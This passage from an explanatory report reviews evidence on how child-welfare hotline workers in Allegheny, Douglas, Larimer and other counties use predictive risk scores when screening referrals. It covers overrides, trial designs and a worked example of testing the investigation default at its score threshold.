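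Workers welcomed a score that agreed with them and ignored scores in the middle of the range. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score surprised them, they usually explained it away rather than reconsidering, saying, for example, that the tool gave too much weight to old reports or lacked the information that a family already had a social worker. One team kept its decision to screen out a child who scored 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems.

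Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important details were missing. After seeing a score of 16, one worker urged the others to take the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to pass an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already reviewing the child's case.

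Two changed decisions seem too few to produce benefits like those in Larimer County. The timing of the score may explain part of the difference. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after they had discussed the case and reached a view, so it could do little except confirm or contradict that view. Larimer County's teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could influence which questions they asked. The transcripts also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when some workers admitted they had not read the training materials.

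In Allegheny County, the software error described earlier also tested how much workers rely on the score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, some of the tool's live database searches wrongly returned zero, as if a family had no record of a particular kind. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. When a score was wrong, staff were less likely to follow it, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

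Staff did not need to detect the error to do this. They could look up many of the same records themselves, so they might have seen earlier referrals that the tool had missed. The finding is good evidence that they did not rely on the score alone. It also shows that they could compensate for missing data, but it does not show that their decisions protected more children, because the researchers judged whether a score was wrong by recalculating the model's prediction.

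Staff also often override correct scores. In the AFST's early period, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" screen-ins, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The county's brief describes interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022), which found that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some ran the tool again with slightly different information to learn how it worked. Others felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree.

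Screeners can therefore override the tool because of good judgement or a misunderstanding, and they can follow it because they agree with it or want to avoid paperwork. The county plans to tell screeners which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse. To do this properly, it would need to know what happened to the children, but it usually does not know this for screened-out children who never come to its attention again.

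Decisions can also depend on who takes the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to screen in a referral, even when the score and other details of the case were similar.

### Evidence from other counties

The Douglas County trial could not show whether the tool makes children safer. It assigned scores to teams on particular days rather than to households. If half the teams had the tool, a family whose first referral went to a team without it would have a 50 percent chance of a scored review at its second referral, and a 75 percent chance of at least one by its third. Many comparison families would then have had scored reviews, which would make the two groups' outcomes more alike. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and Grimon and Mills judge it too small to detect effects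 on children. In the trial, the tool did shorten the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, and teams with scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases.

Because of a technical limitation, teams in another western county could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. When teams could see the scores, they investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the screened-in cases to a less intrusive track. The scores had no such effect on higher-risk referrals, and the changes were small and faded over time. If the benefits in Larimer County also fade, a 17-month trial would overstate the tool's value to a county that uses it for ten years.

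Scores can have different effects later in a case. Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that using risk models during investigations reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by around 1 percent. Investigators decide whether to confirm maltreatment, so the drop could mean that children were safer or that investigators had become less likely to confirm it.

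*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. The trial gave scores to supervisors who decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. Access to the scores increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later referrals. Referrals may have fallen because children were safer, but also because children in foster care were no longer living in the homes that people would report.

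The trial supports Allegheny County's decision not to show scores to investigators, because it shows that seeing a score during an investigation can change which children go into foster care.

### What applies to Allegheny County

The Colorado result is most relevant to the Allegheny referrals that fall under neither protocol, which were 72 percent of the total in 2019. Staff handling these referrals, like those in Larimer County, see a number based on predicted placement and no default decision. But Allegheny screeners recommend a decision to a supervisor, whereas the Colorado workers decided in teams, and discussion may have helped make the score useful.

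The tools also differ in what information workers can add. Colorado's workers knew that their model did not use the current allegation, so they had a clear reason to concentrate on what the caller had said. Allegheny's V2 added details of the allegation to the model, but the county's screeners were unsure what the model included. They may find it harder to tell whether a worrying detail is already reflected in the score or should change their view of it.

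The high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default, differs most from the Colorado procedure. The Colorado data allow an indirect test of whether such a default would help. Among children who scored 20 and were screened out by teams that could not see the score, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the index for screened-out children who scored 20 was only 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.070 for the difference). A default might therefore have protected children when teams had no tool, but once teams could see the scores, they screened out few endangered children.

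Grimon and Mills also compared the teams' results with a hypothetical policy of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. The policy did no better than teams using the tool, even under assumptions that favoured it, unless an investigation had an implausibly large effect. Their trial is therefore stronger evidence for showing workers the score than for acting on it automatically.

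That does not prove that Allegheny should drop its default, which appears to have narrowed the racial gap in screening and may help more in a county where one screener and one supervisor make the decision. But the default makes the choice of target outcome more important. If a high score came from old records, a Colorado team could disregard it without saying so, whereas in Allegheny an investigation would be the expected response.

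The county could test the default without withholding the tool from anyone. Families who score 17 and 18 are very similar, but the default applies only at 18. Suppose staff investigate 50 percent of families just below the threshold and 60 percent just above it, and that 8 percent of children below it and 7 percent above it later have a hospital visit for an injury. After allowing for the small difference in risk between the two scores, suppose the gap in injuries is 1.5 percentage points. Then

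effect of an investigation = −1.5 / (60 − 50) = −0.15

In this invented example, an investigation would have reduced the chance of an injury visit by 15 percentage points for children whose investigation depended on the default. The calculation would not show the effect for children who score 5 or 20, but it would measure what the default achieves at the threshold the county chose. In its 2024 brief, the county still listed an evaluation of the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.
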